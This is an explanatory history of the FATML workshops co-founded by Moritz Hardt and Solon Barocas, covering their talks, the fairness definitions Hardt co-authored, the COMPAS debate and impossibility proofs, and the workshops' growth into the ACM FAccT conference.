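# Moritz Hardt, the FATML workshops and the growth of the algorithmic fairness community

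## How the FATML workshops began and what Hardt did in them

Moritz Hardt is a computer scientist and a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany. In December 2014, he and Solon Barocas, who studies the ethics and policy of data analysis, organized the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FATML). The workshop was held four more times by 2018, when a stand-alone conference grew out of the series. The workshops and the conference both cover algorithmic fairness, the study of whether decisions made or informed by algorithms treat people and groups justly, and of how to measure and change that treatment.

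Much of this work concerns classifiers, which are programs that learn from past examples to sort cases into classes, such as "will repay" and "will not repay". Such a program can discriminate even if it isn't told anyone's race or sex. Hardt explained why in *How big data is unfair* (2014), an essay for general readers. If people made biased decisions in the past, a program that learns from those decisions is likely to pick up the bias. Deleting the column for race does little, because the remaining attributes together usually reveal it. Hardt later called the failure of this approach, "fairness through blindness", the most robust fact in the field, a remark repeated in a review of Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*.

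Clean data would not solve the problem either. There is always less data about a minority, and classifiers generally improve with more data, so they tend to be less accurate for the minority unless the same patterns hold in both groups. Hardt gives the example of a social network trying to spot fake user names. Among white Americans a rare name suggests a fake, but in some ethnic groups most real names are rare. A low overall error rate can hide this problem. If the minority is 10% of users, and the classifier is wrong about half of them and right about everyone else, its overall error rate is only 5%.

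Several groups had worked on such problems before 2014. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into preexisting, technical and emergent kinds in a 1990s paper that Data Responsibly (2024) reprints for students. Data-mining researchers held a workshop on discrimination and privacy in 2012. In theoretical computer science, Hardt co-wrote "Fairness Through Awareness" the same year. Among legal scholars, Barocas and Selbst (2014) argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that data mining can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision makers or find "useful" regularities that are really old patterns of exclusion.

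### The workshop in Montreal

The first FATML workshop took place on December 12, 2014, in Montreal, at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference. The NIPS (2014) workshop book lists Hardt, of IBM Research Almaden, and Barocas, of Princeton University, as the workshop's two organizers. Barocas came from outside computer science. He had a doctorate in media, culture and communication and had co-organized a conference called Governing Algorithms at New York University the year before.

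Hardt and Barocas presented their workshop as a response to the White House. At the start of 2014, President Obama had asked for a study of big data, to be finished within 90 days. In the report that came out of it, *Big Data: Seizing Opportunities, Preserving Values*, the White House warned that decisions informed by big data could have discriminatory effects even if nobody intended them. It called for more technical experts to help prevent this, and for further study of how discrimination can become built into automated decisions. In *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, their description for the conference website, Hardt and Barocas (2014) wrote, "Our workshop takes up this call." Jeremy Kun's *What does it mean for an algorithm to be fair* (2015), a blog post by a contributor to the second workshop, gives a simple example of such unintended discrimination.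 A bank advertises high-interest loans and uses an algorithm to choose the advertisement that each visitor is most likely to click. The algorithm learns from historical data in which poor and less educated people, often from racial minorities, responded to such offers more than others did, so it steers the worst loans toward them.

Hardt and Barocas put these questions to machine learning researchers:

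- How can a classifier be highly accurate without discriminatory bias, and which formal definitions of fairness are meaningful?
- How can one design classifiers that are expressive and still easy to interpret?
- Does a classifier stay accurate once the public can see which statistical signal it relies on?
- Are there practical ways to test whether an existing classifier complies with a policy?

All of these questions are at least partly technical. The organizers wanted participants to understand the legal and normative issues, but they presented fairness mainly as a constraint on applications and a source of new computational problems. That was probably a sensible way to get attention at NIPS, but it left open who should choose among the formal definitions, a question that later organizers raised.

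The text in the printed book differs slightly from the website's. The printed version begins "We propose an interdisciplinary workshop on fairness in machine learning", which suggests that it is closer to the original proposal. The web version says more about accountability and transparency and adds the White House's concern that opaque algorithms threaten people's autonomy.

Hardt had also advertised the workshop to a wider public in his essay *How big data is unfair*, which ends with an announcement of it. He linked to the essay on September 27, 2014, from a post of the same title on his blog. A *Financial Times* column defending predictive policing had prompted the essay. The columnist, Gillian Tett, quoted a former Chicago police computer expert as saying that the department's program had nothing to do with race and consisted of "multi-variable equations". Hardt set out to refute the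 idea that machine learning is fair by default.

One of Hardt's arguments, aimed at specialists, was about training separate classifiers for the majority and minority when they follow different patterns. He objected that this means testing for and acting on race or sex, which many people find objectionable in itself, and that minorities overlap and have fuzzy borders. Good algorithms exist for learning a linear classifier, which adds up weighted attributes and applies a cutoff. But Hardt knew of no efficient algorithm for learning an arbitrary combination of two linear classifiers, so a fair rule might be much harder to compute than an unfair one. He left the question of what fairness would consist in, which was first on the workshop's list, to a future post.

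### The talks and the panel

The fullest account of the day is by Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who was then writing a book on the subject. She published *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014) on her blog, mathbabe, four days after the event. O'Neil was an enthusiastic participant. Barocas and Hardt had put her on the closing panel, as she mentioned beforehand in *FATML and next Saturday's Eric Garner protest* (2014), and she had drawn Hardt's attention to the *Financial Times* column. She missed the introduction and the first two talks because of canceled flights.

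O'Neil arrived partway through a talk by Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research, who used machine learning to study social processes. Wallach later published a near transcript, according to Microsoft's *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences*, and long extracts survive in The Living Library's copy. Wallach argued that bias and inclusion were new problems for software engineers but that social scientists had long worked on them. She said companies and governments should therefore commit to hiring social scientists and build mixed teams, instead of adding one social scientist to every hundred computer scientists. She used the example of real and fake names from Hardt's essay to show that "good performance on average", the usual aim in machine learning, can harm a minority. She proposed starting with an important social question and then collecting the data needed to answer it, even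 when little data about the people concerned is available. O'Neil liked the idea of partnerships but doubted that it would reach every industry. She wrote that technology companies had a history of employing social scientists but finance did not.

Michael Tschantz then presented experiments with Anupam Datta on Google's ads. They started a set of browsers with no cookies, treated each as a fake user, and recorded the ads and advertising profile it received. Fake men and women who were otherwise identical, including in their searches, got very different job-related ads. The men saw far more ads connected with jobs paying over $200,000, though these mostly came from coaching services for job seekers. This is good evidence that a profile's sex affected its ads, but it doesn't establish who was responsible. Google's system might have produced the gap, or the advertisers might have decided that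 men were more willing to pay for coaching. O'Neil added that the same experiment might turn out differently an hour later, because Google's algorithm and advertisers' budgets keep changing, and that real people do not browse with empty histories. The speakers also reported that advertisers could target people by marital status, but users could not see or correct that entry in their own profiles.

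Sorelle Friedler spoke about work with Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian on detecting and repairing unfairness. If a program sorts résumés, removing race is not enough when other attributes, such as zip code, still reveal it. The three had defined precisely when enough of that information has been removed. For the repair, they proposed replacing each person's score with their percentile within their own group. O'Neil gave the example of a mathematics department that wants 40% of its graduate students to be women. With 20 places, for instance, it would rank women and men separately and admit the top 8 women and the top 12 men. She called this essentially affirmative action and counted that in its favor because she thought institutions systematically undervalue women. A reader who thinks the original scores measure merit correctly would not accept the repair, so using it requires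 a judgment about the scores that cannot be made from the data.

After lunch, Ed Felten and Joshua Kroll discussed accountability. They described an encrypted paper trail for algorithmic decisions that an institution could use to prove it had applied the same procedure in every case. Lawyers call this procedural fairness. O'Neil gave the example of punishment for drug use, where such a system might reveal that officials apply the rules differently to different people. But a harsh or biased rule would still pass the test if it were applied consistently.

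David Robinson and Harlan Yu talked about their work in Washington with policymakers and civil rights groups. O'Neil credits both with an important part in the White House report. In the discussion that followed, the group concluded that, because members of Congress tend to hear handpicked success stories, it needed handpicked stories of its own about innocent people whom an algorithm had wronged.

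O'Neil sat on the closing panel with Rayid Ghani, who ran a data science fellowship at the University of Chicago, and Foster Provost, a professor at New York University. Provost described an algorithm that explains the output of a complicated model. If the model predicts from someone's Facebook "likes" that the person is gay, the explanation ranks the likes that contributed most to the prediction. Ghani discussed a system that alerts teachers to students who may drop out, and how transparent it could or should be. The panel and the audience also argued over whether lenders should publish their credit scoring models, and who would benefit if they did. O'Neil admitted she could not remember everything from this session.

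Her account doesn't mention a talk by Hardt, though he may have spoken in the part she missed. He and Barocas brought these people together, and at least one speaker built on Hardt's essay. Wallach told a Microsoft Research podcast (2025) that the workshop had excited her enough to plan on spending about a day a week on the subject. It soon took more time than that, and in early 2018 she became co-chair of Microsoft's internal working group on fairness.

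### Five editions, 2014 to 2018

| Year | Place and date | Host event | Organizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Montreal, December 12 | NIPS | Barocas, Hardt |
| 2015 | Lille, July 11 | ICML | Barocas, Friedler, Hardt, Kroll, Scheidegger, Venkatasubramanian, Wallach |
| 2016 | New York, November 18 | Data Transparency Lab conference | Barocas, Friedler, Hardt, Kroll, Venkatasubramanian, Wallach |
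| 2017 | probably Nova Scotia, August | probably KDD | unknown |
| 2018 | Stockholm, July 14–15 | ICML | unknown |

The 2015 call for papers survives on a Slovenian-language blog, as podatkovje's *cfp. Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015). Hardt was still at IBM. Within seven months, the workshop had gone from two organizers to seven. All five new organizers had contributed to the Montreal program. Wallach and Kroll gave talks, and Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian were the team behind the work on percentiles.

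The organizers had changed their questions slightly, keeping those about accuracy and formal definitions but dropping those about public scrutiny and compliance testing. They now asked how to balance the need for sensitive attributes, such as race, against worries about collecting and using them. This question follows directly from Hardt's argument that blindness to such attributes fails, since nobody can check how a classifier treats a group without knowing who belongs to it. The organizers also asked what ethical obligations machine learning researchers have when their models affect people's lives.

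The Lille program (ICML, 2015) connected the workshop series with older research in data mining. Sara Hajian and Salvatore Ruggieri both spoke on discrimination and privacy, and Toshihiro Kamishima and Kazuto Fukuchi on the future of "fairness-aware" data mining. The contributed papers were mostly about building fair classifiers and how much accuracy they lose, with predictive policing as one test case. Venkatasubramanian moderated the closing panel, which included Friedler and Wallach. The published program lists no talk or panel seat for Hardt.

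By 2016 Hardt had moved to Google. The *CALL FOR PAPERS* (2016) for the third workshop is much longer than the earlier calls and groups its questions under fairness, accountability and transparency. Some of the questions resemble the Montreal talks. One is whether it is possible to prove that an algorithm behaves in a certain way without revealing it, as Felten and Kroll had proposed. Another is how outsiders can run reliable tests on a system they cannot open, as Datta and Tschantz had tried to do. A sharper version of the earlier question about public scrutiny is whether game theory could help to build fully transparent models from signals that people would find very hard to fake. Hardt is known for his work on this kind of strategic behavior, among other subjects, but the call doesn't show who wrote which question.

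The organizers also asked whether the law's definitions of fairness are sufficient, and whether researchers could get beyond the "80% rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a rule of thumb that treats a hiring process as suspect if one group's selection rate is under four-fifths of the highest group's. They asked who decides what counts as fair once fairness becomes an objective for machine learning, and whether it is dangerous to turn such matters into computational problems at all. Hardt and Barocas had presented fairness as an opportunity for computation in 2014, and two years later they and their colleagues were inviting papers on whether this was a mistake.

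The 2016 call is also the best evidence of how the organizers divided the work. Friedler and Venkatasubramanian chaired the program committee, which reviewed submissions. Neither Hardt nor Barocas was on the committee as first announced, although the organizers promised to add more members.

There is little record of the 2017 workshop. *Related events* (2017), a list from the SoGood workshop on data science for social good, includes FATML as the fourth in its series. FATML probably met alongside KDD, a data-mining conference in Nova Scotia that August, but the evidence is indirect. *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning* (Skirpan and Gorelick, 2017) takes up almost exactly the question of who decides, and its header names KDD but no workshop. Skirpan and Gorelick urged machine learning researchers to adopt an openly normative definition of fairness and to bring a broader community into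 the debate.

The 2018 workshop ran for two days. The call by FAT/ML (2018) put new emphasis on causation. The organizers worried that machine learning's usual focus on prediction keeps it from producing useful recommendations, and they invited work on causal inference, the study of what would change if someone intervened. A model might correctly predict that a student will drop out without showing what would help. They also asked how to collect data in ways that limit bias, whereas earlier organizers had mostly taken the data as given.

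Neither the 2017 listing nor the 2018 call includes the organizers' names. The proposers of another NIPS workshop, the *Workshop on Ethical, Social and Governance Issues in AI*, said in 2018 that they had been in touch with "the FATML organizers" but did not name them. Hardt's role is therefore documented for the first three editions but unknown for the last two.

### Hardt as co-founder

Hardt and Solon Barocas co-founded the workshop. The Simons Foundation's *Moritz Hardt, Ph.D* credits Hardt as a co-founder, and the World Science Festival's *Solon Barocas* credits Barocas. The 2014 documents support this, since they name only these two. The order of their names doesn't show who led, because the conference's own listings put Hardt first, O'Neil and Hardt himself put Barocas first, and the later calls are alphabetical.

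The biographies differ on who co-founded the conference. According to the World Science Festival, Barocas also helped launch FAT*, the stand-alone conference of 2018, and his Microsoft Research profile lists only the conference, under its present name of ACM FAccT, as something he co-founded. Hardt's Simons Foundation biography does not credit him with co-founding it. The press release on his appointment in Tübingen, *Social perspective on computer science at the center of research* (2021), calls him co-founder of a "conference" but gives the workshop's name, so this looks like loose wording. Hardt himself seems to make little of his role, as the short biographies on his home page and at the Max Planck Society leave out the workshops.

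No first-hand account has come to light of how the two came to propose the workshop or which of them suggested it. In his essay Hardt wrote only that "Solon Barocas and I are organizing" it. He also warmly praised the article by Barocas and Selbst there, so he knew Barocas's legal work by that September. In the 2021 press release Hardt recalled that he came to social questions through differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what an analysis can reveal about any one person, and then realized that computer scientists had ignored many other such questions for decades. The 2014 program reflected both a legal account of discrimination and a theorist's habit of looking for definitions.

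O'Neil's gratitude to the organizers should be read with some caution. She wrote that when she began to think about these questions in 2011, nobody else was considering them, as far as she knew. But data-mining researchers were already studying them, and Friedman and Nissenbaum had done so earlier still. Her account of the event is more useful. She described people from law, computer science and policy coming together to exchange ideas. Hardt and Barocas had arranged that meeting at a conference that many machine learning researchers already attended.

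## The fairness research Hardt brought to the community

Hardt had already helped write one formal definition of fairness by 2014, when he and Barocas asked which such definitions are meaningful. He co-wrote a second in 2016, and in 2018 he and four colleagues at Berkeley showed that fairness rules like these can harm the groups they are meant to protect.

### Similar treatment for similar people

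The earliest of the definitions applies to individuals. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) required that two people who are similar for the purpose of a decision get similar decisions. Hardt wrote the paper with Cynthia Dwork, Toniann Pitassi, Omer Reingold and Richard Zemel, and it appeared at a theoretical computer science conference in 2012. Their main example came from a newspaper report about a tracking network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments. A credit card company used the segments to decide which card to show each visitor, which raised concerns about steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minorities toward worse credit offers.

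The condition is:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are any two people. M is the classifier, and M(x) is the set of probabilities it gives x, such as a 70% chance of seeing the better card and a 30% chance of seeing the worse one. The distance d(x, y) measures how different the two people are for this task, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1 for a complete difference. D measures how far apart their probabilities are. With only two outcomes, D can be the difference between their chances of seeing the better card. If d(x, y) is 0.1 and x has a 70% chance of seeing the better card, y's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

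The element of chance is essential because a fixed cutoff guarantees a yes to someone just above it and a no to someone just below it, so D is 1 for two people who hardly differ. Giving everyone the same probabilities would always meet the condition, but it would be useless to the company. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the company assign a loss to each outcome for each person. They then look for the classifier with the lowest expected loss that meets the condition, a problem computers can solve efficiently.

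The idea is closely related to Hardt's earlier subject, differential privacy. Differential privacy requires every answer to be almost equally likely from two databases that differ in one person's record. Replacing the databases with people and the answers with decisions gives the fairness condition.

Dwork and colleagues preferred treating similar individuals similarly to demographic parity, the requirement that every group receive a favorable decision at the same rate. They gave the example of an advertiser who must show an ad to HIV-positive people at the same rate as everyone else, but wants to reach people with AIDS. The advertiser can meet this requirement by showing the ad to those with AIDS and withholding it from other HIV-positive people, which still singles out the people with AIDS. Similar treatment of individuals leads to equal group rates only if the groups are close together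 under d, the measure of how similar individuals are. For other cases, Dwork and colleagues proposed "fair affirmative action", which forces the rates to match while still treating similar individuals as similarly as possible.

The main objection is that someone must supply the measure d. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization might propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. They admitted that justifying access to such a measure was among the hardest parts of their framework. They noted that lenders and colleges already compare people using credit scores or combinations of grades and test scores, and they wanted these measures made public. Publishing them would reduce secrecy, but a public measure can still be unjust. If a bad school has lowered a student's test scores, a measure built on those scores will treat two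 equally able students as different, and the condition will then allow a college to treat them differently.

Chouldechova and Roth (2020) similarly argued in *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* that defining the measure would itself require solving a difficult fairness problem. They thought it unclear whether definitions for individuals could ever become practical. Some theorists had tried to use less information, such as the judgments of an arbiter who can recognize an unfair pair of decisions but cannot say how unfair it is. These approaches still assume that a correct measure exists.

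### Equal error rates across groups

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) compared decisions with what people later did, which avoided the problem of defining who is similar to whom. A lender who uses their criteria needs to know which borrowers repaid.

Let Y = 1 mean that a person repays and Ŷ = 1 that the lender approves the loan. G is the person's group, and the vertical bar means "given that". Equality of opportunity requires that repayers have the same chance of approval in both groups:

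Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, Y = 1)

Equalized odds requires this of defaulters as well:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0

A lender who predicted repayment perfectly would satisfy both criteria but would violate demographic parity whenever one group repaid more often than the other. Hardt and colleagues considered this a serious flaw in demographic parity. They also objected that it allows a lender to choose borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the lender approves the same percentage of each group.

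They achieve their criteria by postprocessing, which means changing a trained model's decisions without retraining it:

1. The lender trains a model that gives each applicant a score, in the usual way.
2. Using past cases, the lender works out what share of repayers and what share of defaulters each possible threshold would approve, separately for each group.
3. For equality of opportunity, the lender picks a rate of correct approvals and finds the threshold that produces it in each group. A quick search over the possible rates finds the one that costs the lender least.
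4. For equalized odds, the rates of mistaken approvals must match too, and separate thresholds may not be able to achieve this. The lender then adds chance. In a given group, applicants above an upper threshold always get the loan, those below a lower one never do, and those in between get it with a fixed probability.
5. The lender decides new cases from the score and the group alone.

If the model gives only a yes or a no, the lender can mix its decisions with random ones, as in the example below. Hardt and colleagues proved that if the original score predicts as well as the data allow, the adjusted classifier is the best one that meets the criterion, though not necessarily a good one. They advised lenders to look for better data first, and to use postprocessing only when they could no longer do so.

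The method is also open to Hardt's own objection of 2014 to separate classifiers, since separate thresholds act on race or sex too.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 people in each of two groups apply for a loan. In group A, 50 would repay and 50 would default. In group B, 20 would repay and 80 would default. The lender starts with one threshold for everyone.

| Rule | A: repayers approved | A: defaulters approved | B: repayers approved | B: defaulters approved |
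|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 45 of 50 (90%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Equality of opportunity | 45 of 50 (90%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| Equalized odds | 45 of 50 (90%) | 7.5 of 50 (15%), on average | 18 of 20 (90%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |

With one threshold for both groups, a repayer in B has a much worse chance of getting a loan than a repayer in A. Lowering B's threshold fixes this. Six more repayers in B get loans, but so do eight more defaulters. The lender now satisfies equality of opportunity but not demographic parity, because it approves 50% of A and only 30% of B.

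Equalized odds fails too, because the lender approves 10% of defaulters in A and 15% in B. The lender can raise A's rate to 15% while still approving 90% of repayers. For each applicant in A, it keeps its original decision with probability 93.75%, approves regardless with probability 5.625%, and refuses regardless with probability 0.625%. It then approves 0.9375 × 10% + 5.625% = 15% of defaulters in A and 0.9375 × 90% + 5.625% = 90% of repayers, as before.

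The last step equalizes the groups only by adding errors in A. It changes no decisions in B. In A, 45 repayers still get loans on average, though chance now decides for a few of them, and the lender makes 2.5 more loans to defaulters.

### What the criteria would cost a lender

Hardt and colleagues tested the rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, taken from a Federal Reserve report. The scores run from 300 to 850, and the people fall into four groups: Asian, black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white. The researchers counted someone as a defaulter if they were at least 90 days late paying a debt on any account during the next 18 to 24 months.

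They imagined a lender that makes money on a group of borrowers if at least 82% of them don't default. This was the non-default rate at a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime loans. They compared the lender's profit under four rules with what it would earn by choosing the most profitable threshold for each group.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit kept |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for every race | 99.3% |
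| Equality of opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Among people who would not default, using the same threshold for every race made it much harder for black people to get a loan than for white or Asian people. Demographic parity reversed the pattern. Equality of opportunity removed the gap and cost the lender less than a quarter as much as demographic parity. Equalized odds cost more than equality of opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white people, and the lender had to give up that extra accuracy. It also made lending more cautious, so non-defaulters in every group found it slightly harder to get a loan.

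These percentages are not forecasts for a real bank. Missing payments on any account is far more common than defaulting on a particular new loan, for which the paper gives a risk of about 2% at the same cutoff. The researchers chose the broader measure partly because it made the difference between their two criteria easier to see.

Their argument about incentives doesn't depend on the exact figures. A lender that predicts badly for a small group may refuse most of that group and lose little money. But under either of the new criteria, poor predictions cost the lender money, so it has a reason to improve them.

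Hardt and colleagues also described what their criteria cannot detect. They constructed two scenarios with exactly the same statistics for race, score and repayment. In one, the score draws on race itself, or on a stand-in such as the language someone speaks at home. In the other, it draws only on wealth, which determines who repays and happens to differ by race. Most people would judge these scores differently, but no test that uses only race, score and repayment can tell them apart. The researchers therefore offered their criteria as a way to find possible problems, and did not regard passing them as proof of fairness.

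### The COMPAS dispute and the impossibility proofs

In 2016 a dispute over criminal justice brought the choice between fairness criteria to public attention. COMPAS is a commercial program, then sold by Northpointe, that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the program rated 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. In effect, ProPublica found that COMPAS violated equalized odds.

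Northpointe answered that a higher-risk rating meant about the same for both races. ProPublica's figures support this, since 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with such a rating reoffended. Other critics showed that the scores were calibrated, meaning black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that a data processing error had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the reoffending rate for each rating but has little effect on the error rates that ProPublica complained about, so it doesn't settle the dispute. A deeper problem is that the data record arrests rather than crimes. If police watch black neighborhoods more closely, both sides were measuring fairness against a biased record.

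Both sides could be right about the numbers because the two kinds of fairness conflict. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated in each group, the average score of people who reoffend should be the same in each group, and the average score of people who do not reoffend should also be the same in each group. They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each group reoffends. A score can approximately meet all three only if it comes close to one of these cases.

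Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a paper from the 2016 FATML workshop, reached a similar result with one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program rates as high risk, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom it rates as low risk. PPV is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend, and p is the base rate. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different p, their FPRs must differ. In the Broward County data, p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so p/(1 − p) was 1.04 and 0.64 respectively. With equal PPV and FNR, black non-reoffenders would be about 1.6 times as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating.

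The loan example shows the same conflict. After the last step, both groups have the same error rates, but 86% of the people approved in A repay, compared with only 60% in B. This gives the lender a reason to be more suspicious of approved applicants from B. Equality of opportunity alone avoids the contradiction in this equation because it allows the rates of mistaken approvals to differ between the groups.

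Neither proof shows which criterion is right. Kleinberg and colleagues said they were not recommending one, and Chouldechova called fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. She also showed why it matters how a score is used. If a high-risk rating added a year to a sentence, then with ProPublica's error rates, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months more on average than their white counterparts. If the rating instead brought extra support, the same gap would benefit black defendants. This is a good reason to care most about error rates when a rating leads to punishment, but it rests on a judgment about harm that cannot be derived from the equation.

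### When a fairness rule harms the group it should help

All of these criteria judge a decision at the moment someone makes it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what happens to people afterward. Hardt was the last of the five authors. In their model, a bank may use a different threshold for each group, though they warned that this could face legal challenges. Borrowers who repay gain points on their credit score, and those who default lose points. The change in a group's average score is:

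Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

The sum runs over every score x, where π(x) is the share of the group with that score, τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) is a borrower's expected change in score. As the bank lends to more of the group, it reaches people who are less likely to repay. The group's average score first rises, then falls, and can end up lower than if nobody had received a loan.

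Liu and colleagues assumed that the bank is more cautious than borrowers need it to be, because it loses the whole loan in a default but earns only interest if the borrower repays. Under that assumption, a bank that maximizes profit without a fairness rule never lowers a group's average score. A fairness rule usually makes the bank lend more to the disadvantaged group, which can raise the group's average score or, if the bank lends too much, lower it. The researchers proved that demographic parity and equality of opportunity can each lead to improvement, no change or decline. Equality of opportunity can also make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone, if scores within that group are very unequal.

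They then ran a simulation with the black and white borrowers from the 2003 credit data. They assumed that repaying adds 75 points to a credit score and defaulting removes 150, so a loan raises a borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, the bank wants a chance above 80%. Loans to borrowers between these two figures lose the bank money on average but help the borrower. Demographic parity led the bank to lend to black borrowers well below this range, which lowered their average score. Equality of opportunity did not, and its effect was close to that of maximizing profit. When a default cost the bank ten times its gain, the bank was so cautious to begin with that neither rule did harm.

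The result shows what can go wrong but gives little evidence of how often it does. The model covers one round of lending and looks only at the average score. It assumes that being refused a loan doesn't change a person's score, and the researchers chose the gains and losses themselves. They also found that fairness rules are more likely to help if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group, and unfair underestimation is a common reason for wanting such rules. As an alternative, they suggested raising the group's average score directly, within a limit on how much profit the bank gives up, but this requires a good prediction of how loans affect people. Chouldechova and Roth judged in 2020 that the predictions of most models of this sort depend heavily on their assumptions, so the models show the need to think about long-term effects but don't give reliable guidance.

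Researchers still cite this work, although citations don't show that they accept any one criterion as correct. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) and *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) both cite the definitions of 2012 and 2016. The subtitle of *The Pokémon Theorem*, "Fairness Criteria Can't Catch 'Em All", suggests that the limits of such criteria are still under discussion. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) cites the 2018 paper and later studies of long-term effects. One of these studies, subtitled "Escaping the impossibility of group fairness", concerns policies that change the people they apply to.

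## How the workshops became the ACM FAccT conference

The FATML workshops had no formal proceedings, so people who presented there had to publish their work elsewhere. In February 2018, several of the organizers opened a stand-alone conference, FAT*, which reviewed and published papers itself. The asterisk is a programmers' wildcard and presumably stood for a family of workshops with names such as FAT/ML and FAT/REC. In 2019 the conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists that now publishes its papers. According to its bylaws (FAccT, 2020), it took its present name, ACM FAccT, on January 25, 2020. That year's conference began two days later and still met as FAT*.

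### The first conference

FAT* met on February 23 and 24, 2018, at New York University's law school. In a press release about three weeks earlier, its organizers announced 17 peer-reviewed papers and 6 tutorials and said they expected more than 450 people. A committee of 46 researchers from many disciplines selected the program.

Lawyers and social scientists now had a formal part in that selection. FAccT divided submissions among six tracks, each with its own chairs. The chairs of the law, policy and social science track were danah boyd, of Microsoft Research and the Data & Society Research Institute, and Ryan Calo, of the University of Washington.

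Sorelle Friedler and Christo Wilson, who chaired the program committee, edited the proceedings, which PMLR published in 2018 as *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency*. Two of the 17 papers, one on the legal right to an explanation and one on automated analysis of social media, are each one page long. The editors probably printed only the abstracts so that the authors could publish the full papers elsewhere. In 2026 the conference still offered this option, which matters to scholars whose fields expect them to publish in other venues.

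The organizers also tried to teach researchers the language of other disciplines. Some tutorials on FAccT's program are labeled "Translating to Computer Science" and others "Translating to Social Science". In one, a legal aid lawyer, a statistician and an entrepreneur explained the consequences of jailing people before trial. In another, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton explained 21 definitions of fairness and their politics to social scientists. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gave a keynote on when discrimination is wrong and why, and Cynthia Dwork, Hardt's co-author on "Fairness Through Awareness", was the discussant.

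### Who carried the community over

Six of the seven people who organized the 2015 FATML workshop had a listed role at the first conference. Solon Barocas was general chair, and Friedler was one of the two program chairs. Carlos Scheidegger chaired a track, Joshua Kroll and Suresh Venkatasubramanian reviewed papers and dealt with the press, and Hanna Wallach chaired a session. Neither the committee page nor the program lists Hardt, the seventh organizer, though he may have attended or advised his colleagues informally.

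FAccT lists Hardt, then at Berkeley, as one of four chairs of the statistics and machine learning track at the 2019 conference in Atlanta. The conference had eight tracks, including one for law, policy and critical analysis.

He also had two papers at the 2019 conference, each written with Smitha Milli, Anca Dragan and one other colleague. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* concerns people who change their behavior to get a better decision, such as borrowers who open accounts only to raise their credit scores. A lender can guard against this by raising its threshold, but people who deserved a loan anyway must then work harder to get one, and the burden can fall hardest on a disadvantaged group. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* shows that an outsider can copy a model by collecting enough explanations of how sensitive its decisions are to each input. Both papers bear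 on questions Hardt and Barocas had asked in Montreal about classifiers whose workings the public can see.

Three of Hardt's fellow workshop organizers, Barocas, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, served on the 2019 Executive Committee, which manages the conference. Hardt was not on the committee that year, and FAccT's list of its 19 former members does not include him either. His documented work for the conference in its first two years was writing papers and helping to select them.

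### From 17 papers to 325

dblp's *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT)*, an entry in a computer science bibliography, gives the places and dates up to 2025. The organizers have published submission figures for the last three years.

| Year | Place and dates | Submitted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | New York, February 23–24 | – | 17 |
| 2019 | Atlanta, January 29–31 | – | – |
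| 2020 | Barcelona, January 27–30 | – | – |
| 2021 | online (Toronto), March 3–10 | – | – |
| 2022 | Seoul, June 21–24 | – | – |
| 2023 | Chicago, June 12–15 | – | – |
| 2024 | Rio de Janeiro, June 3–6 | 725 | about 175 (24.1%) |
| 2025 | Athens, June 23–26 | 812 | 218 (26.8%) |
| 2026 | Montreal, June 25–28 | 985 | 325 (33%) |

Attendance is harder to track. The figure for 2018 is an expected 450, and the next is "600-plus" for Barcelona in 2020. The program chairs' reviews of the 2025 and 2026 conferences cover papers and reviewers but not attendance.

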